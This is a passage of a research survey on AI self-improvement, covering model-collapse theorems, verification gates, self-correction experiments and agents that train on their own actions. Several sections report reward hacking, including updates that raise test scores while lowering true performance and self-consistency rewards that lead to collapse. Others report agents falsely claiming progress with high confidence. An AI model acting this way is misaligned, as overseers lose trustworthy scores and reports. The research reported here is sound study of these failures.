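Here $\mu_P$ is the true average and $\xi_t$ is a random training error. With no outside signal, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance of the average is 100 times that of a single error. With a constant outside share of 10%, the variance levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single error, so a fairly small but steady supply of outside signal is enough to keep it from growing without limit.

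The theorem is less general than its wording suggests. In the paper's idealised case, where each model reproduces the mixture perfectly, the models can still converge on the truth even if the outside share shrinks to zero. This happens if the share falls as one half, one third, one quarter and so on, because the starting model's influence also disappears. The outcome depends as much on how quickly the share falls and how large the training errors are as on whether the share tends to zero.

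Popular accounts dropped the conditions. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) presented the paper as showing that self-training is "a fool's errand". In reply, Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* pointed out that Zenil explicitly excluded systems with persistent outside signal, such as a model that learns from unit tests or a Go program that learns from wins and losses. Its conclusion that the theorem describes a system "nobody is building" is right about the main commercial methods, which use outside checks, but goes a little too far. Huang and colleagues' method uses only the model's own ratings, and *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that performance in some self-training runs rose and then collapsed.

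Zenil and two co-authors have since revised the paper, and they now reject the "misleading equation between autonomy and collapse". They accept that a system could run experiments, consult instruments and submit proofs to a checker without people. They also correct the picture of the pure loop, saying that a model that imitates itself perfectly neither improves nor collapses.

The revised version includes an experiment in which learners had to continue sequences produced by 48 hidden programs over 14 rounds of updating. Learners that trained only on their own continuations ended with 54% accuracy and identified one of the 48 programs. When an outside verifier checked randomly chosen predictions, accuracy reached 99% and the learners identified 42 programs. When the learners chose which predictions to check, they identified all 48 in fewer rounds. Every learner agreed perfectly with the evidence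 it had accepted, including those that had learned almost nothing, which shows that internal consistency reveals little about progress. The tasks were small and artificial and the verifier was reliable, so the size of the improvement from verification would not carry over to a shopping agent.

One warning from the first version still applies to agents. If the verifier is a model trained on the generator's output, the system is again learning from its own output, even though it appears to have an independent judge.

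### From proof to testing

A system could do without fallible judges if it changed itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* explains that it starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor. A second component searches for proofs. *2006* (2007), a survey Schmidhuber wrote for AI's anniversary, says the proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, what is known about the environment, and the user's goal, written as a formula. This component searches through pairs of programs and proofs until it finds a proof that switching to the paired program would bring the machine closer to the goal.

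The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. The machine can rewrite the update rule $f$ as well as the agent $\Pi$, which makes this a design for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Before switching, the machine must also prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better program. Schmidhuber therefore argues in *Gödel Machines* that every rewrite is globally optimal. This optimality is relative to the axioms and goal that people supplied, and it covers only improvements whose usefulness is "provable at all".

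Few useful improvements can be proved. To prove that a new checkout script is better, a shopping agent would need axioms about how the shop's website will behave next week and theorems about how a network with billions of weights behaves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that existing evidence does not show that language models have the complete access to themselves that the formal construction assumes. Practical systems instead run the new version on some test tasks and keep it if it does well enough, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites its own code.

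Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examined what is lost in this substitution. They define a gate $V(p,q)$ as a program that always finishes and outputs 1 if agent $p$ should become agent $q$, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Their first theorem shows that no gate can be both sound and complete for every possible candidate. The proof constructs a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on itself and outputs $1 - V(p,q)$ on a fixed test, where 1 is success and the old agent $p$ outputs 0. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ fails the test, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ passes, so the gate is incomplete. The result also holds for randomized gates, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

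This impossibility result rules out only perfect judgement over all conceivable candidates, including ones constructed to defeat the gate. A system can still improve for a long time with an imperfect gate. A Gödel machine avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness, since it skips every improvement it cannot prove. A second result from Moser and colleagues is closer to what developers face. A gate that tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time can reliably find one that improves the test score whenever one exists. But they also construct a formal example of reward hacking, a series of updates that all pass the gate because each raises the test score, even though each lowers true performance.

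*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds a related trade-off for gates that judge changes statistically. If $\delta_n$ is the probability of accepting a harmful change in round $n$, the probability of accepting a good one is at most $C\delta_n^{\beta}$, for constants $C$ and $\beta$, whenever good and harmful changes partly look alike. For the schedules of falling risk that the main theorem covers, lowering the risk fast enough to keep its total finite over endless rounds therefore also limits the total benefit. The limit does not apply to gates that rely on proof. The paper's simplest example of such a gate accepts a change only if the new weights are close enough to the old ones for a mathematical guarantee to hold. This keeps some of the Gödel machine's certainty but confines the system to small steps.

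### What changes when the system acts

The closed-system argument assumes that the world can affect the successor only through the current model. For an agent this is false. When it clicks a button, a website returns an observation $O_t$ that the model did not write, and the inequality becomes

$$I(W; Q_{t+1}) \leq I(W; Q_t, O_t)$$

The right-hand side can be larger than $I(W; Q_t)$, so the successor may contain more information about the world than its predecessor did. Even a pass-or-fail verdict can provide this extra information if it comes from outside the model. In the worked example, when the model succeeds 20% of the time, one verdict carries about 0.36 bits of information about whether the attempt was right. At a 2% success rate it carries about 0.05 bits, so an agent learns much less from each attempt at a hard task.

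Two other assumptions of the collapse theorems often don't hold. Agents usually train on attempts that have passed some filter rather than on a random sample of their output, and developers can keep the human demonstrations in the training data.

How much of the new information reaches the weights depends on the training method. Microsoft's second and third phases trained the action model to predict the next action, not the next screen, so Word's response to a click affected training mainly by determining which attempts the team kept. A world model learns from every screen it observes. But an agent that then practises inside its own world model is again learning from the system's own output, and will keep learning the world model's mistakes until it returns to the real application.

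An agent also learns less about goals from acting than it learns about the world. It cannot tell from an "order confirmed" page whether it bought the jacket the shopper wanted. Only the shopper, or a verifier built on earlier human judgements, can supply that information. An agent's loop can therefore bring in new facts about websites without bringing in any about what people want. Its scores could then keep rising while its results get worse by people's standards, as in Moser and colleagues' series. This limits how far environments can replace people as judges.

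A higher success rate does not necessarily mean a wider range of abilities. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separated the two in an experiment on repairing small logic programs. One agent tried repairs in a fixed order. Another used each failed test to skip repairs that could not work, which cut the average number of calls to the verifier from 1,094 to about 10. Both could eventually solve the same 2,187 tasks. Under a stricter rule about which parts of a program an agent could edit, only 81 tasks were solvable, whatever the search method. An agent that writes itself a new tool might widen the range of tasks it can solve, as looser editing rules did in this experiment, but only within the permissions that someone has granted it.

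None of these theorems gives a rate of improvement for a real agent. Huang and colleagues' bound depends on how often a model already produces its best-rated answer, and nobody knows how often that happens for a task such as inventing a better training method. In their tests, 50 samples included a right answer for most questions, but several of the tests were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, where 50 guesses are almost certain to include the right answer.

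The theorems also leave open whether a model's judgement can keep up with its ability to act. Song and colleagues found that a fixed verifier becomes less useful as the generator gets stronger, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, while a stronger verifier widens the gap between generation and verification. When one model does both jobs, these effects work against each other. Models with more pretraining had larger gaps relative to their room for improvement, with at least some verification methods, but self-training closed the gap within a few rounds. Whether practice on real tasks would reopen it depends on how well agents learn to recognise their own mistakes.

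## Experiments on self-reflection: whether agents can find and fix their own mistakes

In the basic experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again. In one version, it gets outside feedback before the second answer, such as a failed test or a message that the first answer was wrong. In the other, it gets only an instruction to check its work, a setup researchers call intrinsic self-correction. The first version tests whether the model can fix a mistake, and the second tests whether it can also find one. For example, suppose a shopping agent orders a large jacket instead of a medium. In the first version, a person points out the size, while in the second, the agent has to notice it by rereading its order.

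### With feedback and without it

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early success, used feedback. GPT-4 wrote short programs and up to six tests for each, and a computer ran the tests. When one failed, the model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong and could read it during the next attempt. The model's weights never changed. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the method raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. In a text simulation of household chores, an agent built on an older model completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 tries, while the same agent without reflection stopped improving after six or seven. A hand-written rule determined when the agent should give up and reflect, for example after it had repeated the same action with the same result more than three times.

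Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, testing each version on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written explanations, the score stayed at 60%. With explanations but no tests, it fell to 52%, apparently because the model could not identify which programs were already correct and introduced errors into some of them. The rise to 68% and the fall to 52% are each a difference of only four problems, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

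The quality of the tests also mattered. On a second set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, below the 80% that GPT-4 scored alone. On those problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. The method barely helped on 100 simulated shopping requests. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four tries because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

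For trivia questions, Reflexion relied on an answer key to tell the agent whether to try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one that studied sharpening) measured how much such a key contributes by running the same kind of review with and without it, for up to two rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with answer key | Reviewed without it |
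|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

The answer key ends the review as soon as an answer is right, so the model cannot change a correct answer to a wrong one. The key also makes guessing more effective. The common-sense questions have five options, so once the key rules out a wrong first choice, two random picks from the other four will include the right answer half the time. That alone would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, most of the way to 89.7%.

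Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which experiments had made self-correction look more effective than it was. Some compared it with a single answer, although a review uses several times as much computing. When three copies of a model debated a problem for two rounds, producing nine answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Other experiments gave the model poor instructions for its first answer and better ones for the review. When the model had good instructions from the start, its first answers scored 82% on one writing task, and review lowered the score to 75%.

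### When a second look helps

Whether review helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, wrote this as an equation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that review repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,h$$

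Suppose a model corrects 35% of its wrong answers when it reviews its work. If it starts at 50% accuracy, review improves its score as long as it changes fewer than 35% of its right answers to wrong ones, but if it starts at 95%, that limit falls to about 1.8%. Better models therefore need much better judgement to benefit from review, which helps explain why GPT-4 became less accurate on mathematics it could mostly do.

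Zhang tested 29 open models. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On reading, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on mathematics, but it started at 17.4%, far below its usual score on that test, so the second pass may mostly have made up for a badly run first one.

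Newer models do better at correcting themselves when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. After reviewing its answers without any feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed no right answers to wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%. On expert-level questions, which are harder to check, every model tested improved, but only by 1.2 to 7.0 points, and only two of the gains were statistically significant. On those questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. The pattern fits the generation-verification gap. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with using the same amount of computing for independent attempts, so some of the gains may come from trying twice.

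Training can also change how often a model corrects its wrong answers and spoils its right ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of competition mathematics problems. Its first answers scored 52.6%, but its score fell to 41.4% after it reviewed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first and revised answers did not teach it to correct its mistakes. The model learned to give its best answer immediately and leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward in training as making a mistake and correcting it.

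Their method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The first rewards good second answers while holding the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the first and second answers and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The bonus is positive when the model turns a wrong answer into a right one and negative when it does the reverse. After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% on its second.

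Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's score by 11.2 points; after training, it raised the score by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. On mathematics, the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. In a similar experiment on programming, however, repairs rose from 7.9% of problems to 15.2%. Kumar and colleagues' models needed no answer key when tested, but every reward in training came from an answer key or a set of program tests. People had supplied the standard of correctness in advance, and it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to work without such a standard.

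### Reasoning models and their own errors

Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. The working often includes remarks such as "wait, let me check that". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 pieces of mathematical working from each of eight such models. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

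More than 90% of the reflections kept the same answer or replaced one right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text the models wrote and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. The method doesn't count mistakes that a model catches before its first full answer, so reasoning models may correct themselves more often than was measured.

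Reflection was more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions containing either one possible answer or six, with the total amount of text held equal. The models that saw more reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The training made them better at mathematics but hardly improved their ability to correct themselves.

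Models may miss errors partly because the errors are their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training corrected the mistakes in their own replies about 64.5% less often. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of this difference, so the models could often recognise the errors but did not check for them unprompted. Tsui traced this to training data, since ordinary fine-tuning examples contain almost no corrections partway through a response, while data from reasoning models contains many.

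The planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones, though. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Prompting a model to look again can therefore catch a small share of the mistakes it missed. The rest may require knowledge the model does not have. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because their remaining errors were deeper.

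### Judging a whole task

An agent's mistake can be one bad click among fifty, but to train itself, the agent needs to know whether the whole attempt worked. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of each model then read the finished code, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was right. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its repairs worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%.

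The models' estimates hardly separated good repairs from bad ones. This was a more serious problem than overconfidence, which alone could easily be fixed by lowering every estimate. Given one successful repair and one failed one, the models rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. GPT-5.2-Codex also rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs higher than its own, so favouritism is not the general explanation.

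Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the share of failed repairs rated at least 70% likely to be right from 72% to 45% across the models. The ratings would still be a poor filter for training data. With an average success rate of 28%, even if the reviewer accepted every good repair, only 35% of the repairs rated 70% or higher would be right under ordinary review, and 46% when the reviewer was told to look for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues deliberately prevented the reviewers from running tests, which a working software agent would normally do. Their results therefore describe the model's judgement on its own, which an agent has to rely on where no test exists.

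Acting in the world gives an agent more evidence of its mistakes, but the agent has to notice that evidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes. After each action, the model received a camera image and a list of the objects in view. Sometimes the simulator made an action fail or undid earlier work without an error message, for example by making a held object drop to the floor.

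All eight models overestimated their progress late in a task, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One model, told to eat bread, ate an eggplant and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress. In another run the bread fell, and the model took its empty hand as a sign that the bread had been eaten, although the bread was visible on the floor and the simulated hunger level had not changed. False reports like these also distorted the models' forecasts of whether they would finish.

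The models' confidence was still informative. When GPT-6.1 Terra judged its current progress, it gave its correct judgements higher confidence than its incorrect ones 93% of the time, though Gemini 3.8 Flash did so only 63% of the time. All eight models generally lowered their forecasts after an explicit error message. An agent could therefore use low confidence as a signal to stop and check. Yang and colleagues also found that a simple formula could correct much of the overconfidence, but fitting it required the simulator's record of what really happened.

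Even clear feedback does not guarantee a correction. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to check whether the web links they cited worked. GPT-5.1 ended with 0.6% dead links, while the smaller GPT-5-nano ended with 7.5% because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem, in which GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns. In both experiments the more capable models made better use of feedback, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

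### Can models observe their own internal states?

All of these experiments test whether a model can judge its output, but other research tests whether it can report on its internal processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, used a technique called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for text in capital letters. He subtracted the activations for ordinary text to get a pattern representing the concept of capitalized text. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

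Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best place and strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. Because the models reported the injection before it had affected anything they wrote, they could not have inferred it from their own text. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept beforehand, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have relied on some record of its earlier activations.

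Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable", but later work suggests that some of it may go unused. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), open models denied the injection in their answers, even though the probabilities they computed for possible answers carried a signal of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. However, *Latent Introspection* also cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell an injection from an equally odd change to the text they are reading, so they may be detecting that something is unusual without knowing that it is inside them.

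So far this research has little bearing on self-improvement. An injected concept is not a mistake, and none of these experiments tested whether detecting one makes a model better at any task. An agent may not need introspection to learn its weaknesses. If it fails at four checkouts out of five, it can learn that from a log of its results, provided something scores them reliably. Introspection would be more useful where no such score exists, for example if a model could tell a remembered fact from a guess before acting on it.

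### The argument for metacognitive learning

Managing its own learning is much harder for an agent than correcting one answer. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that lasting, general self-improvement requires this ability, which they call "intrinsic metacognitive learning". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and in their account it has three parts: knowing one's abilities, the task and the available ways to learn; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating whether the learning worked, so that the next plan is better. The learning is intrinsic if the agent makes these decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if a procedure designed by people determines them.

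They give two reasons why a fixed procedure will eventually fail. The agent may move to tasks the procedure does not suit, for example when a method built for mathematics with known answers is applied to fine movement. The agent may also outgrow the procedure, for example when it becomes better at solving problems than at checking its solutions. In either case, people have to redesign the procedure.

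Two of their examples show how the work is divided. The STaR method trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves the skills it learns as small programs.

| Part of the learning | STaR | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing its abilities | The agent makes no assessment | The agent keeps track of its skills |
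| Choosing what to learn | People supply the problems and the selection rule | The agent proposes its own tasks |
| Choosing how to learn | People fixed the method | People fixed the method |
| Evaluating the learning | The agent does not monitor it | The agent tracks its progress but does not revise its method |

Voyager did better than a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum, which is evidence that an agent can sometimes choose its own lessons well. But this is only one comparison, in a game where success is easy to check, such as whether the agent has a diamond pickaxe. Liu and van der Schaar say that their broader claim still needs systematic testing. They also haven't shown that intrinsic metacognition is necessary. ByteDance's flywheel improved its model over several cycles with a procedure that engineers wrote, although it stayed within the kinds of task the engineers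 had chosen.

The results on self-assessment are also a problem for the argument. An agent that expects to succeed at 77% of its tasks but succeeds at 22% will plan its lessons badly, because it will see little need for most of them. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that models misjudge their abilities, and propose training self-assessment with human-labelled examples at first. They also point out that judging a learning method can be easier than judging a single action, because the agent can look at the method's results over a long period. That seems right when a reliable test measures those results. Without one, the agent has to rely on the same judgement that failed on the software repairs.

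In most systems, people still set the pool of tasks, the measure of success and the learning method. Agents have taken over the learning method least. Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn as conditions change. In the earlier notation, this means that $\Pi$ changes while $f$ stays fixed. Even with a fully intrinsic learner, as they define it, people could still set the goal and approve each new version.

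They favour dividing the work between people and the agent, for instance by having people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. An agent in sole charge of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people value. They would also confine agents that learn by trial and error to sealed test environments until monitoring is much better.

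## Experiments in which models train on their own actions

A model that often misjudges its own work can still learn from practice if something else judges the work or if its own judgments are right often enough. Researchers have tested this by letting models act, scoring their actions and updating their weights based on the scores. Microsoft's self-boosting phase was a single round of this process. Later experiments repeated the process and had models do more of the work, including writing the practice tasks.

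### The training loop

For the shopping agent, one round could go as follows:

1. A person or a model proposes a task, such as buying a medium navy jacket for under $100.
2. The agent attempts the task, usually several times.
3. A verifier scores each attempt.
4. A training algorithm changes the weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely.
5. A person or a model picks harder tasks for the next round, for example a jacket that must also arrive by Friday.

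Many of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(G)}$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(G)})}{\text{std}(r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(G)})}$$

If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

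The fifth step matters because the agent's success rate determines how often a group of attempts has mixed results. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task will get mixed results in 83% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 2%, only 15% of groups are mixed, and at 95% only 34% are. An agent that keeps the same tasks therefore learns less and less from them as it improves, while one that moves straight to very hard tasks learns almost nothing at first.

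### Agents that practise in software

WebRL, which Qi, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, applied the whole loop to agents that use websites. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes WebRL's main idea as generating new tasks from the agent's earlier attempts. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares results on a set of website tasks called WebArena-Lite. A Llama-3.1 model with eight billion weights scored 20.6% after learning only by imitation, while the version that WebRL's developers had trained and released scored 38.8%. Two other reinforcement learning methods reached 28.5% and 30.3%. The improvement varied across the five task categories. WebRL scored 40.0% against 17.8% for imitation in one category, but 15.4% against 33.3% in another.

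In such systems, the practice tasks often come from a stronger model than the one in training. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes a loop that starts with 1,573 tasks written by Google's Gemini-2.5-pro. After each phase, a smaller Gemini model finds tasks in this pool that resemble the ones the agent failed, and the agent trains on them in the next phase. The loop writes new tasks, by altering failed ones, only for categories in which the pool has few tasks. The agent's failures therefore determine the order of its training tasks much more than their content.

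Most web agents also need demonstrations from another source to start learning. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao et al., 2025) trained agents with task success as the only signal, but its comparison of starting points showed that an initial stage of imitation was important. *OpenWebRL* (2026) explains that small models often lack the knowledge to navigate a website at all, so its training begins with a small set of trajectories from a stronger open model. Without them, a weak agent would spend most of its training time on groups of attempts that all fail.

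In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed people from more of the training process. They wanted an agent to master unfamiliar software without demonstrations, and used three models. They trained UI-TARS, a computer-use model with seven billion weights and the predecessor of ByteDance's UI-TARS-2. A second model judged its attempts, and a third, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the tasks. For each of five programs, including the code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP, the judge first described the opening screen. The task writer turned this description into a guidebook and about 150 simple tasks. After each phase, the task writer updated the guidebook with what the attempts had revealed about the program, then wrote harder tasks.

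The judge in this system looks at the screenshots from a whole attempt and labels each action right or wrong. Training rewards the agent for repeating approved actions, gives partial credit for clicks that land close to an approved one, and discourages rejected actions. After three phases, Sun and colleagues had five specialists, one for each program, which together completed 32.2% of the OSWorld tasks for those programs, compared with 11.3% for the original model and 74.5% for people. A single agent trained on all five programs reached 30.6%. The best result, 34.5%, came from fine-tuning a fresh model on 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts and then running the loop again on that model.

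The improvement depended mostly on the quality of the judge. Sun and colleagues ran each agent three times on a test of 23 VS Code tasks, for a total of 69 attempts. The original model succeeded nine times. After practice scored by an off-the-shelf open model, it succeeded eight times. When the purpose-built judge scored the practice instead, with the same training algorithm, it succeeded 24 times, or 26 when training also penalised the rejected actions.

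On office and professional software, 69% of the attempts that the purpose-built judge passed were real successes, compared with fewer than a third for the off-the-shelf judge. This fits the theory that wrongly accepted attempts do the most damage. Sun and colleagues made the better judge by fine-tuning a small model on 860 of GPT-4o's verdicts, all from the Chrome browser. It also worked on programs that were not in its training data, which suggests that one good judge can serve many applications. But its training still depended on a stronger model, and the tasks were short, each taking an expert fewer than 20 steps.

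*ZeroGUI* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which models write tasks from screenshots and vote on whether each attempt worked. In a second stage, the agent also trains on the test tasks, using the votes instead of the official checks. Gains from that stage show that an agent can adapt to a known set of tasks without the official checks, but they are little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

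Meta's *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains agents without scores. The agent starts from expert demonstrations, and at each step it also tries actions that the expert did not take. One version trains the model to predict what the environment does after each action. Another has the model explain why the expert's action was better and trains it on the explanations. Both versions generally did better than imitation alone across eight kinds of environment. This is one way to train a model on the information in a website's responses, which Microsoft's training largely ignored. The method still needs experts to demonstrate good actions.

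### Self-play, and what happens without a checker

Two-player games have long allowed programs to practise against themselves, because the rules determine who won. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent for reasoning in *Absolute Zero*. One model both sets and solves short programming puzzles. It may write a small program and an input, for example, and then have to predict the output in its role as solver. A Python interpreter runs the program and supplies the right answer. If the solver's average success on a puzzle is $\bar{r}$, the setter's reward is

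$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \bar{r} & \text{if } 0 < \bar{r} < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setter gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves, and the most for one that the solver rarely solves. Zhao and colleagues' models improved at mathematics as well as programming without practice problems from people. But the models had already learned from human text, and people had chosen the programming language, the types of puzzle and the reward rule. The interpreter guarantees that the stored answer is right, but it cannot check whether the puzzle was worth learning from.

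*R-Zero* (2025) applies the same idea to mathematics questions, without an interpreter to check the answers. One copy of a model writes the questions, and a second answers each of them several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The first model gets the most reward when about half of the second's answers match the most common one, so the questions get harder as the second model improves. The most common answer is wrong more often on harder questions, so the quality of the training data falls from round to round, even while the second model's test scores are still rising.

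In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this kind of reward over longer training. Their model answered each mathematics problem many times and earned a reward for every answer that matched the majority. Accuracy rose at first, much as it would have with an answer key. With further training it collapsed, because the model began to give the same final answer to every question.

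Simple arithmetic shows why both things happened. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and the number of attempts is large, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \max_a p_a$$

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. The most common answer is right, and training pushes its probability towards 1, so the model improves. If one wrong answer has probability 0.45 instead, the same training pushes the probability of the right answer towards zero. In both cases, a model earns the highest possible reward by always agreeing with itself, and the easiest way to do that is to ignore the question. This collapse is a form of reward hacking that can happen without a flaw in a test program, because the reward doesn't depend on correctness. Stopping training early can preserve the improvement, but someone needs outside evidence to know when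 to stop.

### A model that trains on its own research projects

Agreement among final answers doesn't help when the work is a research project with no single correct result. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on such projects by using the model itself as the judge. One project was to test a trading strategy on stock-market data and write up the results.

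Each cycle of the method has two stages. In the first, the model writes a workflow, a text that assigns roles to several copies of itself and specifies what each copy must return. The copies carry out the project, and the model compares the outcome with its best earlier one, notes what was better or worse, and revises the workflow. In the second stage, it runs the best workflow for each project 18 times, compares the results in pairs, and trains on the 15 it ranks highest. The training data leave out the workflow, so the new model has to learn to organise the teamwork without instructions. Eight projects produced 119 trajectories for the first cycle.

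Lee and colleagues measured progress using verdicts from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These verdicts were not used in training, although GPT-5.5 had written the projects. On three projects reserved for testing, 53.9% of the verdicts favored the first-cycle model over the original. The second-cycle model was favored over the original in 69.9% of verdicts, and over the first-cycle model in 60.8%. The second cycle therefore seems to have improved the model more than the first did, which is the opposite of the usual pattern, but three projects are too few to establish a trend.

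On four public research benchmarks, two cycles raised the score per output token (a token is a word or piece of a word) to between 1.2 and 1.6 times the original. This measure rises when the model scores higher or writes less. On DSBench, a data-science test, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, well within the variation between runs, so most of the improvement came from writing at least 15% less. On MLR-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On ScienceAgentBench, it rose by about three points, or three of the 102 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, it fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, also within the variation between runs.

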